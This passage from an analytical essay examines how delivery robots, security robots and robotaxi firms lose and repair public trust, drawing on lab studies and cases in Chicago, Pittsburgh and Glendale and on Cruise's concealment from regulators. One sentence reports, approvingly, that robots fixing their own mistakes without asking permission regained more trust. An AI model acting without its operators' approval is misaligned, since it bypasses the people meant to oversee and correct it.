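In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested how a robot could regain trust after making a mistake. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the robot could apologise, promise to do better or give people another reason to trust it. Each approach worked if the robot waited until it next asked the person to follow it, but none worked immediately after the mistake. Rezaei Khavas likewise concludes that such repairs can succeed if the timing is right.

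Nagy cites contrary research by de Graaf and Liefooghe, who found apologies more effective soon after the failure. Both results might hold if an apology helps most when people are about to act on it. In many experiments the next decision comes seconds after the failure, but in an evacuation it can come later. For a city council, the next decision might be a permit hearing months away.

*When Robots Say No* tests an even earlier repair, in which the robot explains itself while the failure is still happening. This could help in the case of the blocked ramp. If the robot announced at once that it had lost power and that help was coming, the woman in the road could decide whether to wait or look for another way up. From an apology the next morning, she would learn only that the operator had noticed the failure.

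### Recovering without words

Robots can also regain trust through their actions. *Oops, I Did It Again* describes research by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. A robot blocking a ramp would do the same by moving out of the way without asking first.

Good performance after a failure can also help win trust back, as it did in Rieger and colleagues' X-ray task and Berger and colleagues' call-centre forecasts. Trust can grow even if performance doesn't improve. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites a study by Alzahrani and colleagues in which people came to trust a small humanoid robot more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed constant. Professional dancers grew to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements, and logistics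 workers came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned when to adjust its suggestions. These people had repeated contact with the machine and could work around its faults, whereas a pedestrian may learn to anticipate a delivery robot but can't adjust its route.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) suggests that one failure doesn't always drive people away. Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building, and for half of them it guided badly. Minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it go wrong. In another test, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

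These participants had seen a performance error, not a norm breach, and they were in a hurry. They may also have assumed that a university experiment would not put them in real danger. Still, the result shows that people can see a machine fail and keep relying on it when that could be dangerous. Repairing trust is therefore not always a good goal, since an apology from a robot that is still faulty could persuade people to follow it into the wrong room.

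### The repairs nobody has tested

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the participants had agreed to interact with a robot. The tangram session took about 30 minutes, and Sebo and colleagues' game had ten one-minute rounds. Experiments this short can't show whether an apology still helps three weeks later, or whether a grievance that seems to have faded returns when the same robot is back on the same corner. Follow-ups over several weeks would also show whether people who stop using a robot start using it again.

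The experiments also leave out bystanders. Participants had a task to finish and often a score to protect, so they had a reason to give the robot another chance. The woman in the road has no such reason. She never worked with the robot, so a repair that persuades people to work with it again would be irrelevant to her. She may want a clear ramp and some assurance that the operator will keep it clear.

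Each robot also addressed one person at a time. In a community, a single apology reaches people who saw the event, people who read about it and people who have been complaining for months, and they can compare what the operator told them. A neighbour who accepts the apology might calm the others, or a disability group might point out that it heard the same promise last year. Either could change the outcome of a permit hearing.

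Above all, the apology came from the robot, whereas after a real robot causes serious trouble, the statement that matters usually comes from a company. Unlike a robot in a laboratory, a company can pay compensation, open its records, change a policy or take the fleet off the street. By the earlier calculation, these steps should persuade people more than words do, provided that a careless company would be unlikely to take them. But a company also has more to hide than Echo did, and its apology may be the first confirmation that anyone there knew about the fault.

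## Disputes over delivery and security robots

Unlike the experiments, case histories involve real operators, bystanders and authorities. They also record the order of events, which can rule out an explanation, since a crash in March can't have caused a refusal in February. They are worse at showing what would have happened without the event, because nobody can observe the same city over the same period without it.

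Published accounts make rejection after a single incident look more common than it is, because people mostly write about incidents that became famous. Suppose robots block people's way 10,000 times in a year, twenty of these incidents reach the news, and ten of those lead a city or campus to suspend the service, while none of the others do. A researcher working from press reports would conclude that half of all such incidents end in suspension, when the true figure is one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but real collections of incidents have the same weakness. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026), which records a delivery-robot crash in Chicago, is based on a single local news report.

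Some incidents become famous because opponents of the robots were already looking for them. Activists in Los Angeles film delivery robots in compromising positions, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. A video that seems to have started a dispute may therefore exist only because the dispute had already begun. Suspensions probably also get more news coverage than resumptions, so rejection can look more permanent than it is.

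Six questions help to compare the cases. What rule, if any, did the machine or its operator break? Who was harmed? How candid was the operator? Had people already organised against the service? Who had the power to stop it? And how did things stand six months later? A case fits the single-breach account if there was little opposition before the breach and the breach caused the rejection, however long it lasted.

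### Chicago before the crashes

Chicago's City Council approved a pilot for pavement delivery robots in 2022. Coco Robotics, a Los Angeles company, launched there in early December 2024, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). Its competitor Serve Robotics (2025) announced its launch in 14 neighbourhoods on 30 September 2025. By February 2026 each company had 50 robots in the city, according to WBEZ's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026).

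Josh Robertson, who lives in Chicago's Lincoln Park neighbourhood, liked the idea of delivery robots at first. In CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, he recalled thinking, as a Star Wars fan, that droids had finally arrived. Then, on a walk with his family, he met one with its headlights shining, and they instinctively got out of its way as people do for a vehicle, although they were on a pavement. In the summer of 2025 he started a petition to pause the pilot until the city published its findings on safety and accessibility, held a public hearing and set clear rules.

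His neighbour Ainsley Harris changed her mind more slowly. She told WBEZ that she had found the robots "kind of cute" but soured on them as more appeared on narrow pavements where she was managing a pushchair, a dog and a child on a bike. This goes against the theory that people mind an unfamiliar technology less as they get used to it. One resident's experience can't refute the theory, but familiarity is unlikely to help when people repeatedly have to step aside for the robots.

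Robertson had hoped for 250 signatures, according to the petition's website, *Chicago sidewalks are for people, not delivery robots* (No Sidewalk Bots, 2025). The table combines the website's updates with counts from news reports.

| Date | Signatures | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | over 800 | Serve had been operating for about eight weeks |
| 27 November 2025 | 1,000 | CBS Chicago had covered the petition two days earlier |
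| 8 December 2025 | over 2,350 | Several more local outlets were covering it |
| 12 February 2026 | over 3,400 | An alderman had just refused to let the service expand in his ward |
| 17 February 2026 | over 3,600 | National publications had picked up the story |
| 20 March 2026 | about 3,700 | The first bus-shelter crash was two days away |
| 25 March 2026 | over 3,700 | The second crash had happened the day before |

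The petition grew fastest between 27 November and 8 December, when it gained more than 120 signatures a day. Serve's launch had put robots in many more neighbourhoods, and the press was telling residents that they could object. No spectacular accident explains the faster growth. By late winter the petition was gaining only about three signatures a day.

Obstruction, the problem that trapped the hypothetical woman in the road, was the most common theme in the incident reports that signatories submitted. CBS News reported that these included problems for people using wheelchairs, walkers and crutches. Some people also reported collisions. Anthony Jonas said he had stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag, and he needed stitches.

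More than 900 people had used the petition's incident form by mid-February. According to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents for 2025, over nearly 30,000 miles of Chicago pavement. Both counts could be accurate, because the companies' permits require them to report injuries, while the form invited opponents to describe any experience, including worries about surveillance. Neither count measures how often robots block people's way. The companies' count also depends on what they accept as an injury. When a Lincoln Park man said he had needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot, the company replied that he had walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim.

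Opposition also varied across Chicago. The 34th Ward had the longest experience of the robots because Coco first tested them there, yet its city council member, Bill Conway, had received "only a handful of questions" about them, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*.

### The ward that refused first

In early 2026, both companies wanted to expand across the 1st Ward, on the city's Northwest Side. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held an online meeting on 2 February, where residents asked the companies about accessibility, data collection and pedestrian safety. His office then surveyed the ward and received about 500 responses, according to Futurism's *You've Been Served*.

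In *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, La Spata (2026) told residents on 10 February that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with further expansion and that neither company would expand. He did not ask Coco to leave the part of the ward east of Wood Street, where it already operated.

The survey is good evidence that opponents were numerous and motivated, but weaker evidence of what the ward as a whole thought. Chicago's wards average about 55,000 residents, so fewer than one in a hundred responded, and people who disliked the robots had more reason to respond. The survey also asked about expansion, and a resident could oppose more robots while accepting the ones already there.

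La Spata refused the expansion almost six weeks before the first bus-shelter crash, and neither crash happened in his ward. Later reports made his decision sound harsher than it was. 404 Media wrote that he would not allow the robots into his district, and Popular Science wrote that he had temporarily banned both companies from operating there. Both articles were about the crashes, so readers could easily think that the ward had expelled the robots because of them.

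### Two broken bus shelters

On Sunday 22 March 2026 a Serve robot drove into the side of a bus shelter in West Town and shattered its glass panel. Two days later a Coco robot broke the glass of a shelter in Old Town. Some outlets date one crash or the other to the Monday in between. Neither crash injured anyone. Video of the Serve robot rolling away through the broken glass had 3.6 million views on X by that Tuesday afternoon, according to Audacy's *Delivery robot goes viral after shattering West Town bus shelter glass*.

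The two crashes did similar damage but had different causes, which both companies had explained by early May. Their accounts appear in *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), from the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once and that the glass was hard to see. Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, said that his company's crash "was not a sensor malfunction." He said that dull light had hidden the glass from the robot's sensors, but also that a remote operator had decided to steer round a post by going through the shelter.

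Serve's crash was therefore a performance error. Coco's is harder to classify, because its operator misjudged the glass but also chose to drive through a space where people wait for buses. Residents might reasonably call that choice careless towards pedestrians, which would make it a norm breach.

The two crashes are almost a natural version of the experiments that compared an error with a choice, except that people reacted before they knew the causes. The day after Coco's crash, while both companies were still investigating, La Spata was already treating the two crashes as a single problem. "Two in seven days is not great," he told the Chicago Tribune, whose report GovTech republished, and he doubted that "this technology" could operate safely in the city. He was judging delivery robots in general, much as Manoli and colleagues' participants judged AIs in general.

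Coco was candid even though the experiments suggest that a company can benefit from blaming its equipment. It might have successfully blamed the light, but it disclosed its operator's decision, and there is no sign that it lost the city's permission as a result. But Coco had first called the crash "rare" and "isolated", and it gave the fuller explanation after public attention had moved on.

A few weeks after the crash, Serve apologized in an advertisement on the repaired shelter. The text, written as if by the robot, joked about taking "breaking into the market" too literally and promised to do better. The joke was possible only because nobody had been sitting behind the glass. Robertson, who has children, told reporters that his first reaction to both crashes had been relief that nobody was hurt.

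The companies also made changes that should matter more than an advertisement. Serve updated its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco told its remote operators never to drive through a shelter and gave them more training. Both companies agreed to pay for the repairs, and workers had replaced the glass in both shelters by Wednesday morning.

No one with power over the pilot stopped it. Mayor Brandon Johnson defended it on 25 March as a way to see what works and what needs improving, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage* (2026). Walter Burnett, the alderman for the ward where Serve's robot crashed, said he would consider the companies' safety performance before deciding whether the robots should stay after the pilot. Even Bayard Elfvin, whose security camera recorded the West Town crash, said the robots didn't really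 bother him and just had "some issues to work out."

The petition also barely grew at first. It had about 3,700 signatures on 20 March, according to WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026), and five days later ABC7 Chicago put the total at more than 3,700. Journalists may have reused an old figure, and people may have signed in the following weeks. Still, there is no sign of a surge like the one in late November, although far more people had now seen a robot do something alarming. Most people who watched the video presumably lived outside Chicago, and many Chicagoans who cared about the robots had already signed.

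### Chicago since the crashes

The service grew over the following months. On 2 June, Serve and the 6th Ward's alderman, Will Hall, held a lunch on the South Side where nearly 100 people met the robots, according to the company's own account, *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward*. Serve bought the meals from local restaurants. Fast Casual's *Wonder, Serve Robotics partner to expand autonomous delivery on Grubhub* (2026) reported that in August the company announced it would carry orders for the delivery platform Grubhub in Chicago and Los Angeles.

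On Monday 31 August, a group of Coco robots blocked a pavement in Chicago's Lincoln Park. A runner filmed them, and the video spread as residents complained about traffic jams on pavements, according to CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026). Coco blamed a deployment error that had made several robots change route at once as they left their station, according to its statement in ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). The company said staff had cleared the pavement within minutes. It apologised to residents and said it had fixed the routing problem and added safeguards.

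The apology was a fairly complete attempt to repair trust, since it gave a cause, admitted the disruption and described a correction. But it came after months of complaints about obstruction, so residents could see the cluster as an extreme example of something they already disliked, even if the software fault was new. Apologising for one morning's routing error doesn't address the complaint that robots take up too much of the pavement when they are working properly.

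On 9 October, two customers filed proposed class actions accusing Coco and Serve of scanning people's faces and hands without the written consent that Illinois law requires. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face* that the complaints also allege the robots scan people they pass on the pavement. The customers also accuse Coco of sharing data with OpenAI and Serve of licensing data to other companies. The law provides for damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

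Both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says it does not use its data to identify individuals. If a court found otherwise, the breach would be much more serious than a broken shelter, because the companies would have taken people's data without asking and then denied it. So far, the suits only show that some users, as well as bystanders, have turned against the operators. One of the plaintiffs had received three deliveries from Serve's robots, the last five days before the filing.

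In early December, Serve expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). More than eight months after the crashes, Chicago had more robot deliveries than before them.

The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. One CBS News article gave both May 2026 and May 2027 as the end date, but the permit's history supports the later one. McDevitt (2025) reported in *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit* that Coco's permit was due to expire at the end of May 2025 and that an alderman had proposed extending it for two years. The city issues such permits for experimental businesses that may endanger the public, and normally doesn't renew them.

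The expiry date has probably helped the robots so far by giving officials a reason to wait, as Burnett did, instead of cancelling the pilot after a bad week. But it could hurt them in 2027, when the pilot will end unless the council votes to extend it. The crashes may still matter if they make nervous aldermen less willing to vote for an extension.

So far, the single-breach account fits Chicago poorly. Thousands of people had signed a petition, and a ward had refused expansion, before either shelter broke. The account fits Robertson better, since he seems to have turned against the robots during one walk. His objection spread because many of his neighbours had also been stepping aside for them.

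### Pittsburgh and Glendale

The real case closest to the hypothetical blocked ramp occurred at the University of Pittsburgh in October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a delivery robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. The lights were about to change, and she was still in the road. The robot belonged to Starship Technologies, which was testing its service on and around the campus. The university paused the tests after Ackerman described the incident on Twitter, but later allowed them to resume.

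The university very probably would not have paused the tests that week if the ramp had been clear. Pittsburgh had no petition comparable to Chicago's, and Ackerman's account was enough to get a response. The case therefore supports the claim that a single event can lead a host to withdraw permission. The decision was also unusually easy because one institution could make it alone, customers did not yet depend on the service, and a student whom the university had a duty to protect had publicly described the danger.

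The Pittsburgh case is much weaker evidence that norm breaches do more damage than errors. Ackerman couldn't tell from the road why the robot had stopped, and the danger would have been the same if its battery had died. The university had good reason to pause the tests whatever the cause.

In Glendale, a city next to Los Angeles, the main objection was that nobody had asked first. Serve had operated there since January 2025, and in spring 2026 the city council voted 3–2 for a moratorium, according to Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots*. Some council members said they didn't know how many robots there were, who ran them or where they had come from. "These robots just appeared on our streets and took over sidewalks," council member Ardy Kassakhian said. The city had neither regulated nor banned delivery robots.

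Another member said he had recently seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an accessible ramp. That kind of incident had been the only argument for a pause in Pittsburgh, but Glendale council members also cited possible injuries and the jobs of human couriers. The vote came within weeks of the Chicago crashes, so council members may have seen the videos, but the reasons they gave were local.

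The vote on the moratorium was close. The mayor, Ara Najarian, called it "a knee-jerk reaction" and noted that restaurants liked the robots. Other members pointed to lower delivery costs, less congestion and possible licence revenue. The pause was meant to give the city time to write rules. Serve said it was disappointed but understood the need for rules, and hoped to return under a new framework. In the meantime, it moved its robots to nearby parts of Los Angeles.

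The robots' move out of Glendale complicates any count of rejections. The city no longer had them, but the company was still running the same machines a few miles away, where customers wanted them and no moratorium applied.

### Los Angeles

Delivery robots continued to operate in Los Angeles despite a long list of complaints. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* attributes several injuries to Serve's and Coco's robots, including a cyclist's head injury and broken collarbone, and mentions damaged property and blocked pavements. The entry is weak evidence on the injuries because it is an AI-generated summary, and its explanation of the event's classification describes humanoid robots and no actual harm.

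Los Angeles has also seen clearer breaches. In 2022 a Serve delivery robot drove under police tape and through what officers believed was the scene of a school shooting, according to 404 Media. The report of a shooting was a hoax. In 2023 Serve gave Los Angeles police footage from one of its robots. Some residents would see that as ordinary cooperation, but others would be alarmed that a robot delivering food to a neighbour could supply evidence about them.

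Neither episode ended the service. Los Angeles was still adding robots in 2026, including the ones from Glendale. Activists filmed the robots, and passers-by knocked them over. People there object to the robots' conduct, but no single incident has led the city to remove them.

### Two security robots

Security robots can offend people by doing what their operators want. In November 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, began using a wheeled robot from Knightscope to patrol around its shelter. Staff had complained of break-ins, discarded needles and tents on the pavement. People living nearby soon threw a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors.

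The city told the charity to get a permit or keep the robot off the pavement, and threatened fines of up to $1,000 a day. News reports then described the robot as a tool for driving away homeless people, and the charity's president said the robot was easier to walk past than an encampment. An international outcry followed. Knightscope denied that the aim was to clear out homeless people, but the charity ended the patrols in December, after about a month.

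This rejection was fast and lasting. People condemned what they understood to be the robot's purpose, which had not changed since its first patrol. The outcry did not follow a long record of good conduct, and an apology for a faulty sensor could not have addressed it. The case resembles Kox and colleagues' example of the car-park security robot, and people directed most of their anger at the charity that had set the robot's priorities.

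The New York police robot dog shows that an early verdict can be misleading. The department had leased the robot from Boston Dynamics. Videos showed it at the scene of a home invasion in the Bronx in February 2021 and in a Manhattan public housing building that April. Critics objected to its cost, to surveillance and to the use of military-looking equipment in poor neighbourhoods. The department ended the lease in late April, months early.

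The robot hadn't malfunctioned or hurt anyone. The videos spread less than a year after mass protests over policing, and the City Council had already passed a law in 2020 requiring the police department to disclose its surveillance technology. The robot became a memorable image of an existing dispute. A police official complained to the New York Times that it had become a target in arguments about race and surveillance. That account is self-interested, but it fits the timing.

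In April 2023, the city announced that it was bringing back the robot dog, whose rejection would have looked permanent six months after its withdrawal. Eric Adams, who had become mayor in the meantime and was more enthusiastic about police technology, presented two new machines costing about $750,000. The people making the decision had changed, but nothing suggests that critics had forgiven the department.

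### How many cases fit

| Case | What people objected to | Opposition beforehand | Who could stop it | Response | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Blocked pavements, then two broken bus shelters | Petition and ward refusal | City Council and city departments | No withdrawal after the crashes | Service grew; pilot due to end in May 2027 |
| Pittsburgh | A blocked kerb ramp | No comparable campaign | The university | Paused tests | Tests resumed |
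| Glendale | Robots arriving without the city's involvement | Complaints about obstruction and safety | City council | Moratorium, by 3–2 | Serve moved its robots to Los Angeles |
| Los Angeles | Obstruction, reported injuries, contact with police | Activists filming the robots | City authorities | No general withdrawal | Service grew |
| San Francisco shelter | A robot seen as driving away homeless people | Vandalism and a city order | The charity and the city | Patrols ended | Robot did not return |
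| New York police | A robot dog in poor neighbourhoods | Disputes over policing and surveillance | The police and the mayor | Lease ended early | Robot dog returned after two years |

Only Pittsburgh clearly fits the single-breach account, and its rejection was a temporary pause. San Francisco partly fits, because an outcry quickly ended the patrols, but people were reacting to a policy and the city had already intervened. In New York, existing critics rallied around videos. Glendale acted on several worries, and Chicago and Los Angeles kept their robots despite incidents that millions of people could watch.

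Six cases can't establish how often a single breach leads to rejection. But the bias towards famous incidents should have favoured the single-breach account, since a city where a robot blocked a ramp and nothing happened would never have been included. The account still fits very few of these cases, which counts against it as a general rule.

Who had the power to stop a service seems to explain the outcomes at least as well as how serious the breach was. The university, the charity and the police department could each stop their own programme quickly, without asking restaurants or customers. The university paused its tests, and the other two ended their programmes. Chicago's crashes endangered people waiting for buses, but the pilot involved two companies, two city departments and a council that had already set a date for deciding. But none of the six cases involves an operator caught hiding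 evidence from the authority that licensed it, the kind of breach that should damage moral trust most.

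## Robotaxi incidents and what followed them

In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. California withdrew Cruise's permission to run driverless cars 22 days later. By then regulators had learned about the dragging and believed that Cruise had kept it from them. Official documents describe the car's driving and the company's conduct in enough detail to examine which of them damaged Cruise's standing.

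### San Francisco before the collision

Cruise had opponents in San Francisco well before October. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour (CPUC, 2023). The city had asked the commission to make such cars meet safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city could object, but only the commission and the state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, had the power to refuse.

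Some residents had been disabling robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Eight days after the commission's vote, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet following a collision with a fire engine. So the company had already lost some of its regulator's confidence before the October collision.

### The collision

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against a red light when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's human driver fled, and the police later judged that driver "most at fault". These details come from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the commission.

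The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the woman and stopped. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, it failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over. The California DMV (2023) found that the car dragged her about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before stopping again.

Nobody at Cruise chose to drag her, so the car's second movement was a performance error with terrible consequences. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible because it clears the road, but almost any human driver who had just run someone over would know to find out where the person was before moving again. An error that no competent person would make can look like indifference, even when it results from a gap in what the sensors detect.

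Cruise counted this as the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles of driving. The company could fairly say that a human had caused the first impact. Cruise might have received some sympathy if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

### What Cruise told each authority

Cruise staff reached the scene within fifteen minutes. A contractor photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials.

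Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had wrongly blamed the company's car for the first impact. Shortly after 1 am, a vice-president asked a colleague for a clip showing "the person landing in front of us and then cut it there". The law firm concluded that staff probably never showed that clip to regulators. Staff planned to play them a 45-second video from nine cameras, which included the dragging, and wait for questions.

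| Who | First account, on 2 or 3 October | When they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator | Video call in which the part showing the dragging did not play | Received the full video that day, but Cruise's written reports left the dragging out |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol | Meeting with a video; the two sides dispute how much of it played | The DMV heard from another agency, and received the full video on 13 October |
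| CPUC | Phone call in which a Cruise employee said the car had stopped on impact | Received the full video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, according to Cruise employees | 3 October, according to Cruise employees |
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit her | Cruise described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October |

The dispute with the DMV over what footage officials saw on 3 October may never be settled. According to the suspension order, the footage ended when the car first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had played the full video, or tried to, over a bad internet connection, but a forensic check could not establish which version was played. In Cruise's favour, when staff brought a different video on 13 October, a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera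 view. However, Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators.

Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud in that meeting. Several employees recalled that some officials didn't watch the whole video because the sight of the woman's injury had shocked them.

The phone call is harder to excuse because a connection problem could not have cut anything out of it. According to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), Cruise did not give the commission a full account for 15 days, then wrote in its blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. Cruise employees maintained that the commission had turned down an offer to see the video. The official who had requested the footage stated under penalty of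 perjury that the only communications on her side between CPUC staff and Cruise were that request and the reply to it, although Cruise could have made the offer to a colleague of hers.

In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned a written report, not the interrupted video calls, so the law firm may still be right about the calls, but the charge Cruise accepted rules out an innocent explanation for the report.

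### Which failure did the damage?

The DMV's suspension order gave two reasons. First, a car that moves off with a person underneath it may not be able to respond safely to collisions with pedestrians. Second, the omission had made it harder for the department to judge whether the cars were safe. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), which covered Cruise's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, also cited a rule against misrepresenting safety information.

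The DMV could have suspended Cruise over the driving alone. One of the rules in the order requires it to suspend a permit immediately if public safety demands it, even if the company has been honest. On the day of the suspension, Cruise's chief legal officer told a colleague that the DMV's main concern was the car's failure to recognise a person underneath it, and listed the disclosure problem second. Five of the eight DMV conditions for reinstatement that Quinn Emanuel lists also concern the cars and how Cruise makes them safe, while the other three concern what the company told regulators.

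The timing suggests that the omission mattered too. The DMV had the full video on 13 October but did not suspend the permits until 24 October. At a tense meeting on 16 October, officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a Highway Patrol official later said they felt "punked". A political consultant told Cruise that the DMV was furious because it believed it had not seen the full video. Agencies need time to investigate, so the delay doesn't prove that the DMV thought the danger wasn't urgent. But officials who felt tricked had plainly lost trust in Cruise as well as in its sensors.

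The two failures also made each other worse. The DMV does not watch the cars drive, so it depends heavily on companies to report what goes wrong. It can treat a serious error as one event in a long record if the company reports it promptly, but if it learns of the error from someone else, it has reason to wonder what else the company left out. Five million miles with no earlier pedestrian injury is good evidence only if the regulator can trust the company's own count.

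Cruise tried to repair the damage. After the meeting on 16 October, a vice-president talked to the Highway Patrol official for half an hour. By her account, the official apologised for his tone, said he still believed in the technology and called himself the company's advocate. She thought she had restored the relationship. Eight days later, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, telephoned the DMV's director, accepted that the company should have drawn attention to the car's second movement, and asked for another way to settle the matter, but the suspension went ahead that morning. Unlike a participant in a laboratory experiment, an official who accepts an apology may not be the one who decides the outcome.

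Given what the car did, Cruise would probably have faced some restriction even if it had been candid from the start, but it is much less certain that the company would have lost every driverless permit in the state.

### The penalties and the end of the service

Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country and recalled them. The official penalties that followed all concerned its reporting.

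| Date | Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Failing to report the crash fully |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Submitting a false report |

The commission's fine was the legal maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and a CPUC judge asked it to explain why it should not pay the larger sum. SFist (2024) complained that the company had got off easily because the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation. It also reported that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million. The NHTSA penalty reported by Chapman (2024) in *NHTSA* was part of a consent order. Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case for three years while Cruise carried out a safety compliance programme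 and cooperated with investigations.

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of this size. On 10 December 2024, fourteen months after the collision, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and that it expected this decision to help lower spending by more than $1 billion a year. It cited the time and money needed to build up the business and the growing competition, but did not mention the collision.

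GM had an interest in presenting its decision to end the service as ordinary business. The suspension must have made the business look worse, since Cruise lost a year of passengers while Waymo was gaining them. But losing a permit didn't force GM to close Cruise, and GM could have kept funding it while it worked through the DMV's conditions. The events of October 2023 therefore explain why Cruise lost permission to operate much better than they explain why GM ended the service.

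### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel. Uber then lost its permission to test in the state, although no one had accused it of hiding a crash.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. At 45 mph, the car was then roughly 370 feet from her. The system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Once it calculated that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and left the operator to act. The operator was looking at her phone and glanced up about a second before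 the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also traced the crash to choices by Uber, which had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The company had supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when the automation seemed to be working. The board attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It added that the pedestrian had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona had not overseen testing properly.

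Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, twenty months before those findings came out. Fortune (2018) reported that Uber had already stopped testing in every city where it operated. In his letter, Ducey called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to meet his expectation that companies would put public safety first. He described it as a broken obligation, although he then had video of the crash and little official evidence about how the company worked.

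The decision reversed Ducey's own policy. He had invited companies to test in Arizona under few rules, as AZPM noted, and earlier that month he had authorised cars with nobody behind the wheel. He had given this permission himself and could withdraw it without consulting a council or a commission. Blaming Uber also drew attention away from the state's lax oversight, which the board later criticised.

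When Uber ended its Arizona programme in May, Waymo was preparing to launch a driverless taxi service in the same state, according to the Associated Press' *Uber ends self-driving program in Arizona after fatal crash* (2018). Participants in the *Algorithmic Transference* experiments held one algorithm's failure against others, but Arizona's government punished a single operator and continued to welcome its competitor. California did the same five years later when it suspended Cruise but let Waymo keep its permits, although San Francisco's city attorney responded to the suspension by renewing the call to reverse the expansion of all driverless cars.

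### KitKat

On the night of 27 October 2025, a Waymo car ran over KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop on 16th Street in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbours knew the cat well and built a shrine outside the shop.

Waymo said that the cat, KitKat, had darted under the car as it pulled away after stopping for passengers. Witnesses disputed this, and surveillance footage that the New York Times later obtained showed KitKat going under the car while it was stopped. The footage also showed a woman crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out, when the car drove off. Waymo's account did not mention that the car had driven off with someone beside it, which upset people most. A driver who saw her there would probably have waited.

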